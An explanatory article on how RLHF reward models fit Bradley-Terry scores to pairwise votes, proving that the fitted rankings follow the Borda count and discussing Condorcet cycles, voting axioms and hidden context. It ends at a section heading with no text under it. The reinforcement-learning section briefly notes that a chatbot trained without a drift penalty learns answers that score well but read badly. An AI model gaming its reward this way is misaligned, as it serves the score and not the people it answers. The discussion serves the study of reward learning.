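# Reward models as positional scoring rules, and the assumption that human preferences are linear and transitive

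## How a reward model turns votes into one score per answer

A reward model is a neural network that gives each answer to a prompt a score, a single number that estimates how much people like the answer. Developers train the network on votes, each of which is a judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. They then use the scores to train a chatbot to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) counts GPT-4 and Claude among the chatbots that depend on it.

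A reward model gives each answer one score, which puts all the answers to a prompt into one ranking. The votes may not fit any ranking, because a majority can prefer answer A to answer B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever of these answers is ranked first, a majority prefers another one to it. Scholars of elections have known about this problem since the eighteenth century. Under standard conditions, a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a method that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for electing people.

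### One prompt, from sampling to training

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so four runs of the prompt "Explain to a child why the sky is blue" give four different answers. One is short and plain, one is built on an analogy, one is long and accurate, and one is cheerful and slightly wrong. People then say which they prefer.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors each ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 votes, so four answers yield 6 votes and nine yield 36. A full ranking cannot record that a contractor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a cycle can appear only after someone pools the rankings of several people, whereas a website that asks for one vote at a time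 can also record cycles from a single person.

The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of votes, so for many pairs the reward model has to predict the share of people who prefer one answer, rather than a single verdict. OpenAI built its reward model from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. The engineers removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of next word, and had the network output one number instead.

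The link between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The model sets

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. Put differently, the difference between the two scores equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), of a vote for A. If the plain answer scores 1.0 and the long one 0.2, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69. The reward model predicts that the plain answer wins 69% of votes.

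*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model in 1952 without knowing of Zermelo's paper.

Training adjusts the network so that its predictions fit the votes. For each vote the loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

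When the plain answer scores 1.0 and the long one scores 0.2, the loss is 0.37 for a vote for the plain answer and 1.17 for a vote for the long one. Training on a vote for the plain answer widens the gap between the scores, while a vote for the long one narrows it. The vote to which the model gave a lower probability changes the gap more. These changes balance out when the predicted share of votes for each answer equals the actual share. If only 60% of people prefer the plain answer, the gap shrinks from 0.8 to ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41.

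With two answers, some gap between their scores always fits the votes, unless the votes are unanimous. With three or more, there may be no set of scores that fits every win rate. Nine answers have 36 pairwise win rates but only 8 independent score gaps, so the scores can fit all 36 only if the votes happen to follow a certain pattern. Otherwise, training produces scores that only approximate the win rates.

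The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Developers therefore have to fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that answers written by the contractors scored zero on average.

In the last step, the chatbot answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original chatbot, because without it the chatbot learns to give answers that score well but read badly. Raheja and Pochhi set out the exact solution to this trade-off, in which the trained chatbot's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 1, the gap of 0.8 multiplies the plain answer's odds against the long one by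 2.2. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 3,000. With a weak penalty, the trained chatbot therefore gives the top-ranked answer almost every time, even if the reward model has ranked the wrong answer first.

### What a single score rules out

A linear order ranks every answer above or below every other, with no cycles. Distinct scores always produce a linear order, because if A scores above B and B scores above C, then A scores above C. Equal scores produce a ranking with ties. A reward model predicts that the higher-scoring answer in a pair will beat the other, so it cannot predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

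Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. When preferences are measured as percentages of votes, transitivity can be defined by weaker or stronger conditions. Suppose A wins 60% of votes against B, and B wins 70% against C.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if A wins at least half the votes against B, and B wins at least half against C, then A wins at least half against C. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, point out that some ranking, possibly with ties, agrees with every majority exactly when this condition holds.

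Strong stochastic transitivity requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates, here 70%. Every model that computes win rates from differences of scores meets this requirement. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that such a model places the options on a one-dimensional scale, where the distance from A to C must be at least as large as the distance from A to B or from B to C. A moderate form, between the weak and strong ones, requires only that A's win rate against C be at least as high as the smaller of the two rates.

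The product rule is even stricter because it allows only one value for A's share of the votes against C. The odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, which here gives 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, or 77.8% of votes.

| Share of votes for A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Strong stochastic transitivity | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | fails | fails | fails |
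| 60% | holds | fails | fails |
| 90% | holds | holds | fails |
| 77.8% | holds | holds | holds |

The product rule is the Bradley-Terry model in another form. If one answer is chosen as a reference and every other answer's score is its log-odds against that reference, the product rule makes the log-odds between any two answers equal to the difference of their scores. Hamilton and colleagues credit I. J. Good with deriving the model from this rule in 1955. A rival model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. It satisfies strong stochastic transitivity but not the product rule. In the example, it predicts 78.2% where Bradley-Terry predicts 77.8%, a difference that few data sets could reveal.

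*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes the product rule as a consequence of giving each model one score on leaderboards that rank chatbots by votes, and notes that the same formula underlies most reward models. Votes can break the product rule and still fit a ranking, as they do in the 60% and 90% rows. Only the 45% row is a cycle, in which no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

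These conditions also concern underlying win rates, which a few votes can't reliably reveal. If three answers are equally good and each pair receives one vote, decided by a coin toss, the three votes form a cycle a quarter of the time. Showing that a cycle is real requires enough votes per pair to rule out chance.

### Ballots, Borda points and cycles

Elections are an older case of the same problem, which is how to combine many people's rankings into one result. A positional scoring rule gives each option points for its place on each ballot, then ranks the options by total points.

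| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Suppose three voters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Plurality voting is the positional scoring rule that gives 1 point for first place and none for the others, so A wins by 3 points to 2. The Borda count uses equally spaced points, here 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. A then gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins.

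An option gets one Borda point on a ballot for each option ranked below it. Its total is therefore the number of votes it wins when the ballots are split into pairwise votes, which is how Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* defines the Borda score. B's 7 points come from 2 votes won against A and 5 against C. B takes part in 10 votes, so its win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A and 20% for C. Ranking by average win rate gives the same order as ranking by Borda points, and win rates can be calculated from pairwise votes without ballots.

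A majority winner, also called a Condorcet winner, is an answer that a majority prefers to each other answer. In the example this is A, which beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2. The Borda count puts B first because B's unanimous win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Fitted Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda order when every pair receives the same number of votes, so a reward model that can score each answer independently would also put B first. The majorities contain no cycle, since the ranking A, B, C agrees with all of them. However, the votes violate strong stochastic transitivity, because A beats C with only 60% of the votes while B beats C with 100%.

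A cycle, or Condorcet cycle, is a ring of three or more answers in which a majority prefers each answer to the next and the last to the first. Three people can produce one if the first ranks the answers A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each person's preferences are consistent, yet the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. No answer beats both of the others, and the Borda count gives each of them 3 points.

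### Where the score came from, and who still uses it

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a number, which gives researchers a reason to convert human preferences into one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People chose the better of two clips, each one to two seconds long, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to fit a reward to those choices. They compared the model to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts who wins. They also added a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same idea to a general-purpose language model. Their contractors preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to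 those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

The usual justification for giving each answer a single score comes from economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a person whose preferences obey a few axioms, including transitivity, chooses as if maximising one quantity. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that the field relies on this theorem, although essentially none of its conditions hold for the preferences that developers collect.

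Large laboratories publish little about how they train on preferences, and Lambert calls industrial practice closed. Most public recipes keep the single score. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, with an output head that produces one number. The company's own language model, DeepSeek-V3, served as an AI judge, voting on the pairs in place of a person. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a helpfulness reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained with a Bradley-Terry loss.

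Openly available reward models that give each answer a single score have done well. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight models on 26 million pairs using only the Bradley-Terry loss. The best version based on the Qwen3 language model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven tests of reward models, against 70.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 70.4 for GPT-4o acting as judges. Those judges date from 2024, so the margin is weak evidence of how a current chatbot would perform as a judge. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training chatbots, still uses the same 8-billion-parameter model for its reward. *Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes an alternative but calls single-score reward models "the standard reward interface in RLHF pipelines".

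Reward models that give each answer a single score no longer cover all of training. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer against a known solution or a test, without votes. For open-ended questions, some developers use a language model that reasons in words before it judges. In 2024, for example, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 assess open-ended answers and vote several times on each (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that single-score models did better than reasoning models at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Single-score models gained little from growing to 70 billion, while reasoning models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion, so the advantage of the single score may belong mainly to small models.

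Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the chatbot on votes without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry formula. An answer's score is now β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained chatbot is than the original to give that answer. Each answer still has one number, so DPO still assumes that preferences form a ranking. To represent a cycle, a developer needs a pairwise preference model, which takes in two answers together and predicts the vote between them without first reducing each to a score.

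## Proofs about the ranking: fitted scores follow the Borda count

A reward model trained on enough votes ranks the answers to a prompt by their average win rate against the other answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for the way developers train chatbots. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the central equation already appears in the early work of Zermelo and of Bradley and Terry, who assumed that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. The ranking result does not need that assumption, so it also covers votes that no set of scores can fit.

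### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Take one prompt and write p(A, B) for the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B. Suppose that people compare every pair equally often, that the supply of votes is unlimited, and that the model can give each answer any score without disturbing the others. The average loss then contains one term for each pair:

−p(A, B) ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) − p(B, A) ln σ(r(B) − r(A)).

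Raising A's score slightly changes this term at the rate σ(r(A) − r(B)) − p(A, B), which is the predicted share of votes for A minus the actual share. At the lowest loss, these rates cancel across all of A's pairs. Adding up over every rival B therefore gives

Σ σ(r(A) − r(B)) = Σ p(A, B).

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A if A meets each rival once, and the right side is the number A actually gets. The model may be wrong about any single pair, but its errors over all of an answer's pairs must sum to zero.

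It remains to show that more wins mean a higher score. The totals for A and B are awkward to compare, because A's rivals include B while B's include A. An imaginary contest of each answer against itself removes the difference. Since σ(0) is one half, this contest adds half a win to every total, and all answers now face the same list of opponents. An answer with score t has a predicted total of

F(t) = σ(t − r(1)) + σ(t − r(2)) + … + σ(t − r(n)).

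Every term increases with t, so F does too. A therefore has a higher score than B exactly when A has more wins. Dividing total wins by the number of rivals gives the average win rate, and ranking by average win rate is the Borda count.

If an answer wins every vote, raising its score always lowers the loss, so no finite score is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a penalty of strength λ on large scores. At the fitted scores, each answer A's predicted wins plus λr(A) equal its observed wins. This sum still grows with the score, so the ranking stays the same.

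The exact balance between predicted and observed totals depends on the logistic curve. If a developer fits Thurstone's normal curve instead, each error has a weight that depends on the gap between the two scores, so the totals need not match and this proof no longer works.

### Why no other positional rule will do

Splitting ballots into pairs preserves their Borda points, so fitting a reward model to the pairs alone gives the Borda ranking of the ballots.

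Unlike the Borda count, plurality voting and the other positional rules need information that pairwise comparisons do not contain. Suppose half of one group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both groups. A model trained on pairs therefore gets the same data from each group, even though B has no first places in the first group and half of them in the second.

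In one of the same two groups, B is second on every ballot, and in the other it alternates between first and last. A positional rule gives B the same total in both only if second place is worth the average of first and third, which means the points are equally spaced. Siththaranjan and colleagues extend the argument to any number of answers. They also point out that some voting rules that don't assign points to places can be computed from pairs, such as the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority. A developer therefore has some choice of rule for the same votes, and gets Borda by using the standard loss.

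### A majority winner in second place

The theorem matters most when average win rates and majority votes give different rankings. In the earlier example, three of the five voters rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A is the majority winner, but B has the higher average win rate.

Solving the balance equations gives B a score of 1.55 and A a score of 1.24, with C fixed at zero.

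| Pair | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42.4% |
| A over C | 60% | 77.6% |
| B over C | 100% | 82.4% |

A's predicted shares add up to 1.2 wins, as its actual shares do, because the two errors cancel. The model underestimates A's share against B by 17.6 percentage points and overestimates its share against C by the same amount. It predicts that B beats A 57.6% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. More votes will not correct this, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number.

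Reinforcement learning then enlarges the mistake. If the original chatbot gives A and B equally often and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the trained chatbot gives B about 21 times as often as A, even though a majority would prefer A.

One could argue for putting B first because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and they note the common complaint that it can reward blandness. Which answer should win is a question of values, but the 57.6% is a forecast of how people will vote, and it is wrong. The majorities here contain no cycle, so neither inconsistent individuals nor an inconsistent group can explain the error.

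The Borda count does not reliably reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with almost the same votes. Answer A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. B has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the others, and C has a value of 2 for everyone. A gets 60% of the votes against each rival, and B gets 90% against C. A is the majority winner and has by far the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, but the fitted scores put B first.

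### What happens when the conditions fail

Developers rarely show every pair equally often, because they sample answers from a chatbot that gives some answers more often than others. Halpern and colleagues also prove the theorem for this case, provided that both answers in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. An answer's score then follows its average win rate against answers drawn from that distribution, so results against common answers count for more.

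In the five-voter example, this can reverse the result. B leads because every voter prefers it to C. If C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled answers, that win counts for too little to keep B ahead, and A moves into first place even though no voter's preferences have changed.

Paraphrases have a similar effect. If we add three rewordings of B that people cannot tell from the original, votes among the four versions split evenly. A then collects 3.0 wins against its five rivals and each version of B collects 2.9, so B loses its lead. Halpern and colleagues expect such near-duplicates to be common, because a chatbot tends to repeat a few substantive answers in many wordings. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives an answer less weight when many others are similar to it. This requires a measure of how similar two answers are, and the choice of measure can change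 the scores.

If developers choose pairs in some other way, the Borda result may fail. Suppose nobody compares B with C. The remaining votes fit perfectly if A scores 0.41 above both, so A comes first. As long as the comparisons connect all the answers, the choice of pairs makes a difference in the long run exactly when the votes violate the product rule.

In practice, the assumptions of unlimited votes and free scores conflict. A typical prompt gets few votes, and with one vote on one pair the observed win rates are 100% and 0%. A reward model can only learn that 60% of people prefer some kind of answer by treating similar answers to similar prompts alike, which ties their scores together, so they are no longer free. The Borda ranking is therefore an idealisation of what a real reward model learns, and how closely the model matches it is an empirical question.

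Siththaranjan and colleagues ran one such test in an artificial setting. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone, while options at or above 0.8 were worth double their number to half the people and nothing to the rest. The average value therefore rises steadily with the number, and the option at 1 has the highest. But its average win rate is 55%, the same as that of the option at 0.45. The fitted scores closely followed the win rates rather than the average values, as the theorem predicts. The options had only one dimension, though, so they were far simpler than text.

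### Strong minorities and hidden context

The votes record people's preferences, but not the reasons for them or how strong they are. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the model's input, such as the voter's identity or the standard the voter was told to apply. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant. As a result, the minority lose advice they may need to afford college because the majority found it slightly annoying.

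An answer's Borda score equals its average percentile across people, where each person ranks all the answers by their value to that person. A student who finds the advice vital and a student who finds it slightly better than the alternatives can both rank it first, and their rankings count equally.

Replacing the Borda count would not solve this, because votes don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, answer B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so B is better on average. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so B is worse on average. The votes split 50–50 in both populations, so no method that uses only these votes can pick the better answer in both.

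The rule still affects how bad the worst case is. Halpern and colleagues report bounds by Gölz and colleagues for people who value each answer between 0 and 1 and vote by the Bradley-Terry model with sharpness η. A larger η means that people pick their preferred answer more reliably. When η is large, the best answer can have about η times the average value of the Borda winner, and no rule that gets one vote from each person can guarantee a ratio better than about η/2. Borda's worst case is at least twice as bad as necessary, but much of the loss would remain under any such rule. Collecting two votes from each person can help because, under some further assumptions, it reveals how opinions are distributed, which single votes cannot do.

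Using the Borda count causes no problem when disagreement resembles random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people's deviations from the average value are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape, the fitted scores rank answers by average value. The ranking can differ from this when some answers divide people more than others do. They also caution against overcorrecting, since a system that gives extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

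Their experiment with language models used votes that Anthropic had collected under two instructions. Some voters chose the more helpful and honest answer, others the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs, each with a safe answer and a harmful answer to a prompt designed to defeat safety training. A model trained on the helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs. A model trained on the harmlessness votes did so in 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer. The model trained on both sets of votes scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1%.

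To get this result, the researchers had to hide the context more thoroughly than the original data did. Most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could guess from the prompt which standard applied. The researchers therefore used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data by the opposite standard. The experiment shows how a single score mixes two standards when the model cannot tell which one applies, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. It also did not compare the scores with Borda totals, so it is weak evidence for the theorem.

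The remedy they tested has the reward model predict a range of values for each answer, then judges the answer by the low end. The better of two versions cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Judging by the low end still gives each answer one number, so it produces a ranking.

Borda also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. In the five-voter example, two of the three people who favour A could claim to prefer C to B. B would then drop from 7 points to 5, and A would win with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues rely on work by the philosopher Michael Dummett for this property, and did not test whether anyone votes this way. A contractor who sees a few pairs and does not know how others will vote has little chance to plan this, but an organised group voting on a public website has more. Changing the rule would not fully solve the problem,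 because by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every deterministic rule with three or more possible winners, apart from dictatorship, sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

### When answers share parameters

Economists often judge voting rules by axioms, conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires the rule to rank A above B if everyone prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking.

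The Borda count meets the first condition because everyone who ranks A above B gives A more points than B. It fails the second, as the five-voter example shows.

Ge and colleagues show that the first guarantee also fails when a model cannot set each answer's score independently. They study linear reward models, which compute an answer's score as a weighted sum of fixed numbers, called features, that describe it. This corresponds to freezing a language model and training only a final layer on top of it. For the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide family of similar losses, they construct a set of answers and voters for which the best-fitting weights violate both axioms. Every voter prefers one answer to another, but the model gives the preferred answer the lower score.

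*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler example of how this can happen, with one voter and the model's weight vector limited to length 1. Answer A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 0) and C at (−0.1, 0.1). The voter weights the two features by 0.5 and 1, and so values A at 0.5, C at 0.05 and B at 0. The model lowers its loss most by separating A from the other two, which depends almost entirely on the first feature. The best weights are about 0.998 and 0.055. They give C a score of −0.094 and B a score of 0, although the voter prefers C to B.

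When several voters disagree, no explicit limit is needed, because a large score gap incurs a heavy loss on every vote that goes the other way. This limits the score differences, so fitting favors the comparisons that reduce the total loss most. The model can therefore fit a pair poorly even when everyone agrees on it, if its answers differ only slightly in their features.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that making the model more flexible by any fixed amount does not guarantee Pareto optimality. Even with only three voters, Pareto optimality can fail when the score is a polynomial in the features of any fixed maximum degree, or when it comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights.

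These proofs fix a model and then construct answers on which it fails. For polynomials of degree 10, the construction uses 112 answers. This shows that failure is possible, but not how often it occurs. The linear case also assumes fixed features, whereas most commercial reward models adjust them during training. Perfect agreement among many people is rare, so the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. There, an answer could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher score.

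Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, linear models regain Pareto optimality if the differences between compared answers in the comparison data have equal length and are spread evenly across all directions of the feature space. Even then, pairwise majority consistency can fail.

Ge and colleagues tried changing the rule instead. Their first version uses only which answer the majority prefers in each pair. Linear models then satisfy pairwise majority consistency but fail Pareto optimality, as does every linear rule that uses only the direction of majorities. A modified Copeland rule satisfies both. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it takes the answers that some set of weights could put there and chooses the one with the most majority wins. It never ranks an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. The researchers describe their results as theoretical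 and did not train a chatbot with the rule.

### One vote per pair

If the standard loss breaks such basic conditions, its success in practice needs explaining. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose that the way developers collect votes removes the problem. They assume that people compare every pair of answers to a prompt and that exactly one person judges each pair, since a second opinion would double the cost.

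Every observed win rate is then either 0% or 100%, and an answer's average win rate depends only on how many rivals it beats. Among K answers, one that beats all the others has K − 1 wins, and no other answer can have more than K − 2. It therefore comes first. If the votes form a complete ranking, the win totals run from K − 1 down to zero, and the scores reproduce that ranking. With one vote per pair, Borda and Copeland are the same rule. (Some scores have no finite optimum here, but a small penalty on large scores supplies one and leaves the order unchanged.)

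The proof is sound, but the majority in it is one person's judgment. Suppose a different person, drawn at random from the five voters, judges each pair. A beats both rivals with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and B beats both with probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three votes form a cycle and all three answers get the same score. B therefore comes first more often than A, even though A is the population's majority winner. If one person ranks all three answers, as the contractors for InstructGPT did, A comes first 60% of the time because 60% of the population favours A.

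A reward model learns from many prompts at once. When the same kind of choice recurs across them, the model averages over the people who judged it, which brings back the shares of 60% and 100% and the Borda ranking. The result of Xiao and colleagues therefore describes how well scores reproduce a particular collection of votes. It does not establish that the scores agree with the majority of the people those votes represent, which the explanation of practical success would require. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency "largely incidental", a product of the budget.

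Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers who can collect several votes per pair take the majority verdict on each pair before fitting. If each score can be set freely, this produces the Copeland ranking and satisfies the axioms. In the five-voter example, A has two majority wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems already reduce votes to majority verdicts, usually to remove noise. This also removes the difference between a narrow majority and a unanimous one. The reward model ranks A correctly but predicts that A nearly always beats B, even though two of the five voters prefer B.

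### Richer representations

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that more detailed features have a drawback, although the linear results might suggest that a reward model needs features detailed enough to tell all answers apart. A reward model first turns each answer into a list of numbers, called its representation, and then computes the score from that list, so two answers with the same representation must get the same score.

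Dong and colleagues divide the model's excess loss, its loss above that of a perfect predictor of votes, into two parts that add up exactly to the total. Embedding loss comes from answers that people distinguish but the representation does not. Agreement cost comes from votes between distinguishable answers that no set of scores can fit. A finer representation reduces embedding loss but tends to increase agreement cost, because the scores then have to fit more comparisons.

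Their example has three answers in a cycle, each beating the next with two thirds of the votes. A coarse representation merges two of the answers, and the votes between the merged pair and the third answer average 50%. A fine representation keeps all three apart, but the best scores are equal, so the model again predicts 50% for every pair. The excess loss is about 0.057 per vote in both cases, but it is all embedding loss in the coarse case and all agreement cost in the fine case.

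More generally, if a finer representation preserves every distinction in the coarser one, a reward model can ignore the extra detail, so with an unrestricted choice of scores the lowest achievable loss cannot rise as the representation becomes finer. Dong and colleagues prove that lower bounds on the two parts of the loss move in opposite directions, which is compatible with a total that never increases. In experiments on simulated votes, joke ratings and sushi rankings, they often found the lowest total at an intermediate level of detail. Something other than the division into two parts must explain that, such as imperfect fitting, groupings of answers that do not nest, or limits on the allowed scores. The evidence gives developers little reason to prefer a coarser representation merely to hide disagreement.

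The paper's measure of disagreement is more useful. It adds the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, and the sum is zero if the votes obey the product rule. For the cycle with majorities of two thirds, the sum is 3 ln 2, or 2.08. For the earlier example, in which A beats B and C with 60% each and B beats C with 90%, it is 2.20. The votes in that example have a consistent majority ranking, but by this measure they are further from the Bradley-Terry model than the votes that form a cycle. A test that counts only cycles would not detect this larger departure.

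## Proofs about the votes: how consistent people produce cyclical majorities

Voters who each rank the options in a linear order can still produce a cyclical majority, as in the earlier example with three people. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in 1785.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

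Each majority is a different pair of voters. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A.

In the strongest cycle of three answers that consistent voters can produce, every majority is two thirds. A ranking of three answers agrees with at most two of the steps "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If the same people vote on every pair, the three win rates therefore add up to at most 2, so they cannot all exceed two thirds. For a cycle of k answers, the limit is (k − 1)/k. If every majority in a cycle of three were 75%, either some people would have cyclical preferences themselves or different people would have judged different pairs.

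The paradox does not go away if every person has a private score for every answer. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with these values:

| Answer | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If person 3 valued A at 90 instead of 9, A would have by far the highest average, but every vote would stay the same. A cycle in the votes is therefore compatible with a ranking of the answers by average value, but the majorities are not enough to determine that ranking.

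Cycles between chatbots can arise even if everyone agrees on the value of every answer. In another example from Munos and colleagues, one chatbot gives answers worth 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, a second gives answers worth 1, 6 or 8, and a third gives answers worth 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. A reward model can still represent these preferences because it scores individual answers, but a leaderboard that gives each chatbot one score cannot represent the cycle.

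### One person with several criteria

One person's preferences can form a cycle in the same way, with criteria in place of voters. Nurmi's *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* gives the example of someone comparing three universities. The universities rank A, B, C on publications; B, C, A on teaching; and C, A, B on influence outside the university. If the person prefers whichever of two universities is ahead on most criteria, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

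A voter comparing chatbot answers could do the same with accuracy, clarity and brevity as criteria. Nurmi considers such preferences reasonable, since a person may prefer A to B on different grounds than B to C, although he accepts that transitivity is plausible for sums of money. The argument goes back to May's *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), which held that in many economic situations utility theory cannot represent people's preferences even approximately.

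The cycle depends on how the person combines the criteria. Someone who scores each answer for accuracy, clarity and brevity and adds up the points will always have a ranking, possibly with ties. So will someone who puts accuracy first and uses the other criteria only to break ties. Two equally important criteria can't produce a cycle, because a majority of two requires both to agree. The example proves that a sensible method can lead one person into a cycle, but experiments are needed to find out how often people use such a method.

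### When scores can match every majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when scores can match the direction of every majority, so that A scores higher than B whenever more than half of people prefer A. The scores need not predict the size of the majority. If no pair is tied, such scores exist exactly when the majorities contain no cycle.

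One half of the proof is immediate, since scores cannot form a cycle. For the other half, we suppose the majorities do not form a cycle. We start from any answer, move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. The walk cannot return to an earlier answer, because that would complete a cycle, so it must stop at an answer that nothing beats. We put this answer first, remove it, and repeat the walk with the rest. This gives a ranking that agrees with every majority, and any scores that decrease down the ranking agree with every majority too.

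To find out whether there are any cycles, it is enough to check every set of three answers, because any cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If B beats D, then A, B and D form a cycle. If D beats B, then B, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces a longer cycle to three answers. With nine answers, there are 84 sets of three to check.

The theorem gives the condition under which suitable scores exist, but it does not guarantee that training finds them. The five voters in the earlier example produce no cycle, yet the fitted scores put their majority winner second. Liu and colleagues give an equivalent example. The absence of cycles is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to match every majority.

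### How likely a cycle is among random rankings

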